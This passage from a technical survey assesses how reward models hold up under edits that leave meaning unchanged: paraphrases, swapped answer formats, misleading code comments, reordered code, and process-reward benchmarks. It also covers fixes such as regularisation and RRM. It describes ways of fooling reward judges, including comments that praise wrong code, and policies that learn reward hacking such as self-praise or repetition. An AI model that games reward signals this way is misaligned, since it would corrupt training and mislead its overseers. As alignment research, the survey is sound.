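| Maths | Answer formats swapped between the responses | 89.4% | 78.9% |
| Code | The comment "bad" on every line of both responses | 91.0% | 89.1% |
| Code | "bad" on every correct line, "good" on every incorrect one | 91.0% | 31.8% |
| Code | The other response's code appended to each response | 91.0% | 42.6% |

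The first row matches the audit by Zang and colleagues, in which quotation marks in the prompt also did little harm to most models. Look-alike letters did far more harm, lowering accuracy almost to chance. A reader can't tell a Cyrillic "е" from a Latin "e", but the model receives different tokens. Language models seldom make such substitutions, so this failure probably matters less in training than the drop in accuracy suggests.

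One of the two edits with comments is a control for the other. The models lost only 2 points when "bad" was added to both responses, so the comments don't make the code hard to judge. When the comments praised the wrong code and criticised the right code, the models usually preferred the wrong code. A policy trained on such scores could learn to praise its own work.

The quoted response is a less convincing test because the prompt tells the model to ignore some text, and the better response then repeats that text word for word. A judge might reasonably suspect that the response had copied it.

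### Why the test compares rankings

Few edits leave quality exactly unchanged, so Wu and colleagues require only that the reward model score the same response higher before and after the edit. Most of their edits change both responses, and some change only the prompt.

Their main measure is the change in accuracy, which can hide some of the failures. Suppose an edit to 100 pairs turns 15 correct rankings into errors and corrects 5 others. Accuracy falls by only 10 points, although 20 rankings change. The share of rankings that change is therefore at least as large as the fall in accuracy, and may be larger.

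For the same reason, a rise in accuracy is also a failure of invariance, which a developer who checked only for falls would miss. QRM-Llama3.1-8B ranked 70.6 per cent of pairs correctly before StressTest added meaningless phrases and 83.5 per cent afterwards, so the phrases changed at least 12.9 per cent of its rankings.

Wu and colleagues also found that some edits that barely lowered accuracy still changed the scores drastically, and they warn that this could make reinforcement learning unstable.

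### Paraphrases, swapped formats and empty phrases

The next table gives each model's accuracy before and after three of the edits. The first seven models are scalar and the rest are generative. The paper reports GPT-4o's results only to the nearest point.

| Model | Paraphrase | Swapped answer format | StressTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 90.2 → 75.8 | 92.8 → 79.9 | 90.8 → 87.4 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 89.9 → 77.9 | 91.5 → 85.7 | 90.3 → 87.0 |
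| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 90.5 → 75.0 | 95.3 → 72.7 | 91.6 → 84.6 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.6 → 73.4 | 98.2 → 90.6 | 87.6 → 82.5 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B | 75.0 → 65.3 | 55.3 → 52.8 | 70.6 → 83.5 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 88.2 → 80.3 | 94.0 → 94.9 | 89.5 → 87.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 83.0 → 68.5 | 90.8 → 71.4 | 84.8 → 79.3 |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3 → 77.9 | 94.6 → 79.9 | 90.5 → 89.2 |
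| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 91.8 → 82.0 | 97.3 → 82.6 | 93.1 → 91.8 |
| Self-taught-evaluator-Llama3.1-70B | 90.7 → 75.8 | 84.1 → 78.7 | 89.2 → 88.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85 → 79 | 79 → 59 | 84 → 82 |

QRM's low starting figures are hard to reconcile with its place in the leaderboard's top ten. The paper averages its results differently from the leaderboard, but that seems unlikely to explain a starting accuracy of 55.3 per cent on maths. The team may have run the model differently from its developers, so QRM's results call for caution.

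For the paraphrase edit, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rewrote the prompt and both responses, with instructions to preserve their meaning and style. One prompt was a request for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response, "Dolphin and shark", became "Shark and dolphin". The worse response, which listed three kinds of animal, became a wordier sentence listing the same three.

Every model became less accurate, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The team checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand, so some may have removed the difference between the responses, but this is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Average accuracy fell from 87.3 to 75.2 per cent. If the models were right only half the time on pairs that had lost their difference, about a third of all pairs would have to be faulty to cause that fall. That would be a high error rate for a language model given explicit instructions.

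Typing errors lowered accuracy less than fluent paraphrases did. Replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 30 per cent of words reduced average accuracy by only about 5 points. The models may depend heavily on choice of words, or paraphrasing may make the two responses more alike, because the same language model rewrites both. People would have to judge the paraphrased pairs to settle this.

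#### Swapped answer formats

In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, using a LaTeX command, while the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "Answer". A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly from this accidental clue alone. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged. After the swap, a model that relied only on the box would get every pair wrong, while one that ignored the format would do as well as before.

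Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2's accuracy fell from 95.3 to 72.7 per cent, so the swap changed its ranking on at least 22.6 per cent of the pairs. InternLM2's accuracy barely changed, so a reward model can judge these solutions without the clue. The scalar models' scores generally fell for correct solutions and rose for incorrect ones, as they would if the models rewarded the box.

GPT-4o also lost about 20 points, although the team only prompted it to compare answers. A preference for boxed answers may therefore be common in language models, not only in those trained as reward models.

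#### StressTest

StressTest is the edit in the suite most similar to a repetition probe. It appends five phrases to the prompt and to each response, each chosen at random from "and true is true" and "and false is not true". The scalar models other than QRM lost 2 to 7 points, and the generative models lost at most about 1.

The difference may arise because scalar models usually compute their score at the last token, which in StressTest is part of the meaningless text. Generative models write or predict a verdict after reading both responses, so the added phrases are less likely to dominate the verdict. This is only a plausible explanation, because there are so few models and two of the generative ones are much larger than the rest.

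StressTest can't show whether reward models reward repetition, because it adds the phrases to both responses. Testing for that would require comparing each response's score with and without the phrases.

### Changes at the top

18 of the 28 edits changed which of the seven scalar models had the highest accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that RewardBench overestimates reward models and may rank them in the wrong order.

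The count of 18 matches the paper's figures if the leader is the model that was most accurate, before the edit, on the pairs to which the edit applies. That was the smaller Skywork model for half of the edits, InternLM2 for those covering the whole benchmark, URM for maths and the larger Skywork model for safety. On code, GRM-Llama3.2-3B and InternLM2 tied at 96.3 per cent, and treating InternLM2 as the leader would reduce the count to 15.

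Some of the changes are too small to mean much. After five rounds of translation into Spanish and back, the smaller Skywork model lost first place to GRM-Llama3.2-3B by half a point. Other changes are substantial. URM led on maths by 2.9 points before the team swapped the answer formats and trailed InternLM2 by 4.3 points afterwards.

Neither size nor type made a model robust to every edit. The Self-taught evaluator has 70 billion parameters and lost less than a point on StressTest, but its accuracy on safety pairs fell from 90.6 to 8.2 per cent when the prompt included an instruction to play an amoral chatbot. With the same edit, the accuracy of Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, a generative model about a ninth of the size, rose from 91.4 to 95.9 per cent.

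### Code in the wrong order

None of the 28 edits shuffles words or sentences, though one swaps neighbouring letters within words to imitate typing errors.

The edit closest to an order probe appends the other response's code to each response. The better response then contains the correct code followed by the incorrect code, and the worse response contains the same two pieces in the opposite order. Only the first piece runs, because it ends with a return statement, so the edit doesn't change whether either response works.

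A reward model that ignored order would do no better than guessing. Three scalar models did about that well, at 47 to 50 per cent. The other four did worse: 39.0 per cent for InternLM2, 21.3 for QRM, 14.6 for the smaller Skywork model and 12.8 for URM. These models were sensitive to order, but they usually gave the higher score to the response with the correct code at the end, where it never runs.

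As with StressTest, the cause may be the position of the score, which is taken at the last token, just after the code that ends the response. But GPT-4o also scored only 45 per cent, so this can't explain every failure. A model may recognise good code without working out which lines will run. Only the Self-taught evaluator, at 81.1 per cent, did so fairly reliably.

This is a much harder test of order than OpenAI's shuffled sentences, because both responses contain the same material and neither looks scrambled. It provides little evidence about whether these models would give a lower score to a story told in the wrong order.

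### Process reward models

PRM-BiasBench applies controlled edits to step-by-step solutions. The abstract of a 2025 version of *Reward Under Attack* introduced the benchmark, and Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) describe it in full in a later version. They started with solutions from ProcessBench, where people have marked the location of errors, and used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit. Unlike reWordBench, PRM-BiasBench measures how much a single solution's score changes.

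The team tested two process reward models with 7 billion parameters each. Skywork's model estimates the chance of success at each step, so the team used its score for the last step. Qwen's model is meant to find the first error, so they used its lowest step score. The table gives the mean change, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Expected change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM |
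|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | None | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Make it wordier | None | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Make it more concise | None | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reorder statements within a step | None | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Pair the solution with another question | Large fall | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Change the numbers in the question | Large fall | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
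| Add an unfounded assumption | Large fall | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Remove the question | Large fall | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

The first four edits, including reordering, hardly changed either model's scores. Reordering turned a step saying that Josh has 2 apples, got two more and so now has four into a sentence that gives the total first and then the reason. Because GPT-4o kept the reworded step sensible, this edit tests whether scores stay stable when the order changes, not whether the models can detect steps in the wrong order.

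Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o check that each edit had its intended effect, then inspected by hand only the cases where the score moved by more than 0.5. This selective review makes the models look slightly too good on the first four edits, because reviewers could remove faulty cases with large score changes but never saw those with small ones. It makes the models look slightly too bad on the other four. If an added assumption was harmless, the model was right to keep its score, but nobody reviewed the case, so it still counted as a failure.

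The two columns are also hard to compare. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a mean fall of 0.85 is possible only if the original solutions averaged at least 0.85. Qwen's model must have given most of them high scores. Skywork's model could have scored them much lower, so its fall of 0.45 might be nearly as large a share of the original score.

#### Conflicting results for the wrong question

The paper's text contradicts its table on solutions paired with the wrong question. According to the text, Skywork's model reliably penalises the mismatch, with most score changes near −0.8, while Qwen's largely misses it. But in the table, the average fall is larger for Qwen's model than for Skywork's. Skywork's changes have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15 per cent of them could be −0.8 or lower.

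The paper is similarly inconsistent about unfounded assumptions. One figure caption says Qwen's model missed them, but the model's scores fell by 0.78 on average, which suggests that it caught most. The text says that many scores fell by a full point and others hardly moved, which fits the table better.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. The table supports a narrower claim, because scores from Qwen's model changed a lot when the numbers were changed, even though the solution remained just as fluent. Both models' scores changed less when the question was replaced with an entirely different one. This may be because changed numbers contradict a particular step, while a question about a rope doesn't contradict any step in a calculation about walking to work.

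Two other benchmarks give reason to doubt that process reward models are robust. *PRMBench* (2025) found that many of them are biased towards positive scores, and that some open models were worse than random guessing at detecting errors. A model with this bias will pass most invariance probes because it scores nearly every step as correct. *EST-PRM* (2026) changed the structure of solutions without changing whether they were correct, and found that process reward models were highly sensitive to such edits, though their main weaknesses differed. The stability in the first four rows of the table may therefore hold when the wording changes but not when the structure of the argument does.

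### When the meaning changes

A reward model can also fail by missing a small but important change in meaning. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests this with Contrast Instructions, which pairs similar prompts that need different responses. In one pair, the first prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing and the second asks about ROM, each with its own correct response.

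The test has two parts. In the first, the model scores each response to the RAM prompt and should score the correct one higher. In the second, it scores the RAM response paired with each prompt and should score the pairing with the RAM prompt higher. The team built such cases from datasets for question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing, and trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the same datasets.

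| | Choose the right response | Choose the right prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Reward models, average of four datasets | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The second column is a weak test of a scalar reward model, because the Bradley-Terry loss does not train it to make scores comparable between prompts.

The first column is more worrying because these models did little better than guessing at a task close to the one they were trained for. They scored 47.7 per cent on summaries, where one of the paper's examples pairs a story about a woman who lost her home in a storm with one about a couple having fertility treatment. Even a rough comparison of names should match each summary to its article. By contrast, OpenAI's 2020 models chose the right title for a post at least 97 per cent of the time.

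The models may explain the difference, because the team adapted a 2023 base model by training only a small set of added weights. The human figures are also approximate, since they come from a majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 cases. The results now serve mainly as a warning that a reward model can learn to judge responses while almost ignoring the prompt.

RM-Bench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues that inserts small errors into correct answers, varies both the meaning and the style of responses. Each correct and incorrect response has a concise version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of these, the correct response has the more elaborate style in three, and the incorrect response does in the other three.

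The best model in the original study, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose correctly 89.0 per cent of the time when the correct response was more elaborate, 74.7 per cent when the styles matched, and 46.6 per cent when the incorrect response was more elaborate. The model is an earlier version of the smaller Skywork model in reWordBench, whose accuracy fell sharply when the incorrect maths solution gained the box. In both tests, presentation often outweighed correctness. Liu and colleagues published these results in 2024, and later reward models have scored much higher on RM-Bench.

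### Results from 2026

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested newer models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. It used the reward model's gradients to search for paraphrases that would reverse its preference, with up to 15 rounds of rewriting, rather than applying the same edit to every response. Such a search can find failures that a fixed set of edits would miss, but its success rate measures how easily an attacker can reverse a ranking, not how often ordinary rewording would do so.

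The study also used only pairs that the model had ranked correctly at first, so every reversal is an error. In reWordBench, some rankings changed from wrong to right. Comparing the reversal rate directly with reWordBench's falls in accuracy would therefore make the newer models look worse than they are.

No 2026 study appears to have tested generative reward models that judge text on a set of edits as broad as reWordBench's. The closest recent evidence comes from robotics. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) asked models that process images and text whether a robot had carried out an instruction, then paraphrased the instruction while keeping the robot's behaviour the same.

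In one setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switched their verdicts between success and failure for more than half of the recorded attempts. Two models trained specifically to score robots, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were much more consistent. The study concludes that size alone isn't enough and that training for the task matters. Its results may not apply to text, since the specialised reward models tested in reWordBench lost more accuracy than GPT-4o when the text was paraphrased.

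## Why do reward models fail, and can training fix it?

A reward model can fail a probe because people's choices in the training data favoured a spurious feature, because the language model it was built from was already biased towards that feature, or because the edited text is so unlike the training data that its score means little. Training can reduce some of these failures, but models trained with the best-documented methods also lose some accuracy on ordinary text. Training on a probe also makes that probe much less informative as a test.

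### Telling the causes apart

OpenAI's larger 2020 reward model often scored a doubled title above a single one. This may be because its labellers tended to choose longer summaries. Another possible explanation is that repeated text was easy for the underlying language model to predict, and nothing in the preference pairs corrected for this. No summary in the training data was a bare title, so both scores may instead have been close to arbitrary. The pass rate fits all three explanations, so a developer has to change one part of training at a time to tell them apart.

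| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The labels favour the feature | Train the same language model on pairs where the feature is equally common in better and worse responses | The failure shrinks |
| The language model brings it along | Train different language models on the same pairs | The failure varies with the language model |
| The text is too unfamiliar | Test edits at increasing distance from the training data | Scores become less reliable as the distance grows |

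The size of a failure also hints at its cause. In reWordBench, replacing letters with look-alikes lowered accuracy almost to chance, as one would expect if the text were unfamiliar to the models. Adding comments that praised the wrong code lowered accuracy far below chance, so the models must have been responding to the comments.

### Features that the labels favour

Labels can create a spurious feature, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed in *RRM* by planting one. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10 per cent of the preferred responses in their training data and to none of the rejected ones. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from a language model, added the phrase to the start of a random 5 to 50 per cent of them, and had reward models pick the best. A reward model that ignored the phrase would pick responses with it about as often as they occurred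 in the sample.

An ordinary reward model picked them more often than a second model whose training data the team had also rebalanced, using a method described below. The comparison did not include a reward model trained without the planted phrase, so some of the preference may have been there already. But both models started from the same language model, Gemma-2-9B, and differed only in their training pairs.

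Real preference data contain many features at once, which makes their effects harder to isolate. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two versions of a 435-million-parameter reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The project had trained the earlier version on three other datasets, and the later one on those plus Anthropic's 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text for 19 features, and the team fitted the regression

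r(t) = α + Σ βₖfₖ(t) + error,

where fₖ(t) is 1 if text t has feature k and 0 otherwise, and α is a baseline for the pair. The coefficient βₖ, which the team calls the feature's imprint, is the number of points that go with the feature when the other features are the same.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Each model's scores span 14 or 15 points, so a change of scale can't explain these shifts. The added preference data evidently trained the model to reward harmless text and to reward eloquent text less than before.

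The source of the preference for eloquence is less clear. The earlier version had already learned from other preference data, so the 1.40 may not come from the language model alone. Eloquent answers may also be better in ways that the 19 features leave out, and the regression would count some of that as an effect of eloquence.

The team reduced this problem by having another language model change the tone of about 1,600 pairs while keeping their meaning. The later version agreed with the labels on 71 per cent of the rewritten pairs, compared with 74 per cent of the whole dataset. Of the five features the team examined, only a change in how positive the text sounded made new errors significantly more likely, raising the odds by 12 or 13 per cent.

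An agreement rate of 74 per cent is low for pairs that the model trained on, but unreliable labels may be part of the reason. Both versions disagreed with the human choice on 18 per cent of pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference on those pairs, it agreed with the human choice only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent on pairs where both versions agreed with people. GPT-4 Turbo could share the reward models' errors, but Revel and colleagues also checked pairs by hand and often couldn't tell the two responses apart.

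### Preferences from the language model

A reward model's scores could retain traces of the probabilities its underlying language model assigned to words before any preference training. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such traces in ten open reward models. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. They also asked for the best and the worst thing ever.

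Common words usually scored higher. Because positive words are more common in English, the team repeated the analysis, controlling for how positive each word was.

| Question | Models that favoured common words | With the control for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Sentiment seems to account for most of the effect for "best" and none of it for "worst". The team suggests that the rest may come from the language models. This is plausible, but the other two explanations also fit. Labellers may prefer familiar words, and preference data contain few rare tokens or one-word answers, so the scores for these may be unreliable.

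A later experiment provides much stronger evidence because it held the preference data constant. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference pairs with the same settings. The Llama model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma model did, while the Gemma model ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher.

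With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. In runs of different sizes, closing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from those built on the other two after that many pairs.

The difference existed before preference training. For each possible one-word answer, the team calculated

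½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. Without the weight ½(p + q), words that neither model would ever write could dominate. A word with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a log ratio of 6.9, but its weighted value is practically zero. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest value of 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" the second lowest. The versions of Llama and Gemma from before instruction training also ranked achievement and relationship words differently.

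This experiment concerned values, and nobody appears to have run it on shuffled or repeated text. Researchers could use the same design, training several language models on the same pairs and comparing their pass rates. Some format preferences may have the same origin, since GPT-4o also favoured boxed answers.

### Text unlike the training data

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, studied how reward models perform on unfamiliar text. They trained reward models on 51,200 pairs labelled by an existing reward model instead of people. They then tested these models on new prompts, on responses from four language models that had written none of the training data, and on both together.

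The team traces part of the problem to the way a scalar reward model computes its score:

score = |w| × |h| × cos ψ.

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the text at its last token, w is the list of weights in the final layer, |h| and |w| are their lengths, and ψ is the angle between them. If |w| is 1 and cos ψ is 0.02, a representation of length 175 scores 3.5 and one of length 185 scores 3.7, although both point in the same direction. In the experiments |w| stayed near 1, while training spread out the values of |h|. The range of |h| also differed between familiar and unfamiliar text, so scores could shift for reasons unrelated to quality.

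The team added a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss, equal to a constant times the square of the average score in each training batch. As printed, the penalty only pulls the average towards zero, so a batch with scores of 10 and −10 incurs none, although the paper presents it as a limit on extreme scores. Training with the penalty still made |h| more uniform and improved agreement with the labelling model on unfamiliar text. A policy trained with an 8-billion-parameter version of the penalised reward model wrote responses 40 per cent shorter on AlpacaEval 2.0, and its win rate rose by 7 per cent.

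The unfamiliar texts in these tests were still ordinary, fluent responses. A phrase repeated thirty times is probably much further from the training data, so unfamiliarity is a plausible but untested explanation for failures on such edits.

### Changing the score without retraining

Some developers try to correct a reward model after training. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tried to reduce bias from length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. They ran 500 RewardBench examples through a reward model and found the neurons whose activity at the last token rose or fell most consistently with each feature. When scoring new text, they fixed those neurons at their median activity so they no longer varied with the feature.

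In one example, the reward model FsfairX scored a long, heavily formatted answer about an invented "autumn hormone" 0.016 higher than a short, correct answer about why leaves change colour. After the intervention, it scored the wrong answer 0.063 lower than the correct one.

The average effect was small. The table shows FsfairX's accuracy on *RM-Bench* when the correct response had the more elaborate style and when the incorrect one did. The other two methods correct only for length.

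| Method | Correct response more elaborate | Incorrect response more elaborate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Length effect estimated from the scores | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The estimated length correction largely replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. Fixing neurons avoided that trade-off but left FsfairX about as biased as before. It worked slightly better on GRM, a smaller model, where accuracy rose from 45.7 to 47.6 per cent when the incorrect response was more elaborate. One reason may be that the tuning procedure selected 1.7 per cent of GRM's neurons but less than 0.1 per cent of FsfairX's.

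Most of the neurons that followed these features were in the early layers, which suggests that the models pick up format from the surface of the text. This doesn't explain why format affects the score, because any language model probably needs to represent paragraphs and exclamation marks, whether or not labellers favour them. Repeating the analysis before and after preference training would show what the labels changed.

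### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues used training to make a reward model more robust to edits. They had a language model paraphrase each response in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate single responses, and trained their reward model to minimise

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, y′))².

Here x is the prompt, y the response, y′ its paraphrase and s the human rating. The first term penalises scores that differ from the rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase, and the team set its weight, α, to 10. Without the first term, a model could reach zero loss by giving every text the same score.

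For comparison, the team trained another reward model with plain data augmentation, which treats each paraphrase as one more response with the same rating:

(RM(x, y) − s)² + (RM(x, y′) − s)².

Suppose the rating is 3 and the model scores the response 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.6. The augmentation loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, while the regularised loss is 0.04 + 10 × 0.36 = 3.64. If the model instead scores both texts 2, the augmentation loss rises to 2 and the regularised loss falls to 1. Regularisation therefore penalises a difference between the two scores much more heavily than a difference from the rating.

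The table shows accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and on the edited pairs in reWordBench.

| Category | Standard training | Plain augmentation | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

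On Chat, the edits lowered the standard model's accuracy by 15.3 points, the augmented model's by 12.2 and the regularised model's by 7.9. The smaller drop makes regularisation look better than it is, because the drop also shrinks when accuracy on the original pairs falls. Of the 7.4 points by which regularisation reduced the drop on Chat, 4.3 came from higher accuracy on edited pairs and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. On Safety, regularisation reduced the drop from 9.2 to 5.8 points but lowered accuracy on both the original and the edited pairs. The team says this is probably because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples.

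The loss of accuracy on Chat Hard, where the differences between responses are subtle, suggests that a model that learns to ignore changes of wording may also ignore a changed word that matters. Running a directional probe with small factual errors before and after such training would show whether this had happened.

The team also used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses from the same language model. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, the regularised model's choices won up to 59 per cent of comparisons with the standard model's. This is encouraging, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the training paraphrases. Regularisation could have raised the scores of text in its style, which it might also favour as a judge. Human judges would settle whether the regularised model's choices are better.

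### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Paraphrasing leaves the original labels in place, so it can't correct a feature that the labels favour. RRM, the method that Liu and colleagues tested with the planted phrase, is meant to correct this problem. In ordinary preference data, both responses answer the prompt, so a reward model can learn to favour bold text or a stock opening regardless of the prompt. RRM adds pairs in which these features don't help predict the preferred response.

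For each prompt, the method adds the preferred and rejected responses from two other prompts chosen at random. With the original two, this makes six responses and 14 new pairs. Eight of these pairs compare an original response with an added one, and the original is labeled as preferred because it is on topic. The other six compare two added responses and are labeled as ties.

Suppose, for example, that 60 per cent of preferred responses and 40 per cent of rejected ones contain bold text, independently of each other. In the original pairs where only one response has bold text, that response wins 69 per cent of the time. In the eight new pairs with a winner, bold text is equally common on both sides, so the response with it wins half the time. Across all nine, it wins 52 per cent of the time. The paper offers a proof that training on the expanded data completely removes the influence of such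 features, but the original pairs stay in the training set, so it is more accurate to say that training dilutes that influence.

Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach the model much. The team ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these pairs expanded the data from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61 to 84.15 per cent. Accuracy rose by 14 points on Chat Hard but fell from 94.58 to 90.62 per cent on Reasoning. The team suspects that such features matter less in maths and code. The policies improved more clearly. Their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.46 to 52.49 per cent, and their average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Leaving out the ties made little difference.

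The borrowed responses are usually about another subject, so a reward model learns relevance from the extra pairs better than it learns fine distinctions between two answers on the same topic. Srivastava and colleagues instead have a language model write altered answers, guided by a causal graph that specifies which attributes should affect quality.

### What training on a probe does to it

Suppose a developer finds that a reward model favours repeated answers, adds a thousand pairs of single and doubled answers to the training data, and sees the pass rate rise to 99 per cent. The model may have learned that repetition adds nothing, or it may have learned only to mark down exact copies and still reward a point restated in new words. New test cases with doubled answers can't distinguish the two, because they contain exact copies, as the training pairs did. RoBERTa's training on shuffled articles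 raised the same doubt about what the model had learned.

Training can also make a probe less useful as a test even if the developer never meant to train on it. RRM adds training pairs that teach a reward model to prefer an on-topic response to one taken from another prompt. A test like OpenAI's, which uses the title of a random post, closely resembles these pairs, so a high pass rate on it is little evidence of other kinds of robustness.

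The developer therefore needs to hold out whole kinds of edit from training, as well as individual cases. The held-out kinds should include some related to the training edit and some unrelated to it.

| Edit used in training | Related edit to keep back | Unrelated edit to keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole answer | Restate its points in new words | Shuffle its sentences |
| Paraphrase the response | Translate it into another language and back | Swap the answer formats |

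If the pass rate rises only for the training edit, the model has probably learned to recognise that edit. A rise on the related edit suggests it has learned something about repetition or wording in general, and a rise on the unrelated edit suggests it has become more robust to edits in general.

Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases, so their results can show whether training on one edit helps with others. On Chat, regularisation reduced the drop in accuracy from 5.0 to 1.4 points for paraphrases and from 15.9 to 8.3 for the other edits. The improvement extended well beyond paraphrases, although the other edits include translation into Spanish and back, which is itself a kind of paraphrase. On Reasoning, the drop grew slightly for paraphrases, from 4.9 to 5.5 points, but shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 for the other edits. Training on an edit therefore doesn't guarantee improvement on that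 edit when the test covers subjects missing from the training data.

Choosing between models by their pass rates on a probe also makes the probe a less reliable test, even if none of its cases enter the training data. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a reward model, each with a true pass rate of 80 per cent, on separate samples of 200 cases. By chance alone, the best of them would pass about 85 per cent. The developer should test the chosen version again on new cases, including at least one kind of edit that was not used in training or selection. If that result leads to more training, the next test will need a different kind of edit.

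## What do these tests miss, and what does held-out evaluation miss?

Held-out accuracy can miss a fault that affects the ranking of only a few pairs, even if a policy would learn to exploit it. Probes can expose such a fault only if someone thought to test for it. Neither kind of test reliably predicts how good a trained policy will be.

If repetition determines which response is better in 1 per cent of held-out pairs, and the reward model gets all of those pairs wrong, these errors lower its accuracy by at most one percentage point. On a test of 2,000 pairs with accuracy near 90 per cent, the standard error is 0.7 points, so a developer could easily attribute the drop to chance.

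Training a policy against the reward model can make the same fault common. The policy that maximises reward with the β penalty gives each response its starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose 1 per cent of the starting policy's responses repeat themselves and the reward model scores them 0.4 above all others. With β = 0.05, their odds grow by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000, so 97 per cent of the optimal policy's responses repeat themselves. Training usually stops before reaching this optimum, but it moves the policy towards it.

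Averages can mislead during training too. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies whose task success rose while one failure became more common. The evaluation of the visual reward model hid its errors on the cases that training made more frequent.

### Faults that nobody thought to test

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of over-optimisation to a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A tester could easily probe for this by adding apologies to answers that don't need them, but few would think to do so before seeing a policy that kept apologising.

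Faults can also be more or less common in probes than in real use. Every pair in OpenAI's repetition test had a doubled title, which a policy might never write. The larger reward model passed on 58.4 per cent of these pairs, but a developer also needs to know how often a policy would produce doubled titles.

Most probes make one edit at a time, so they can miss faults that appear only when edits are combined. Suppose a correct answer scores 0.5 more than an incorrect one, and extra length and added headings each raise the incorrect answer's score by 0.3. The reward model passes both probes, but the two edits together add 0.6, so it prefers the incorrect answer. Ten edits form 45 pairs and 120 triples, too many for most testers to check by hand.

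Testing edits one at a time doesn't show what a combination will do, because the effects don't simply add up. In the audit by Zang and colleagues, translation alone significantly lowered the confidence of twice as many reward models as translation combined with added detail and formatting did.

### Where held-out pairs come from

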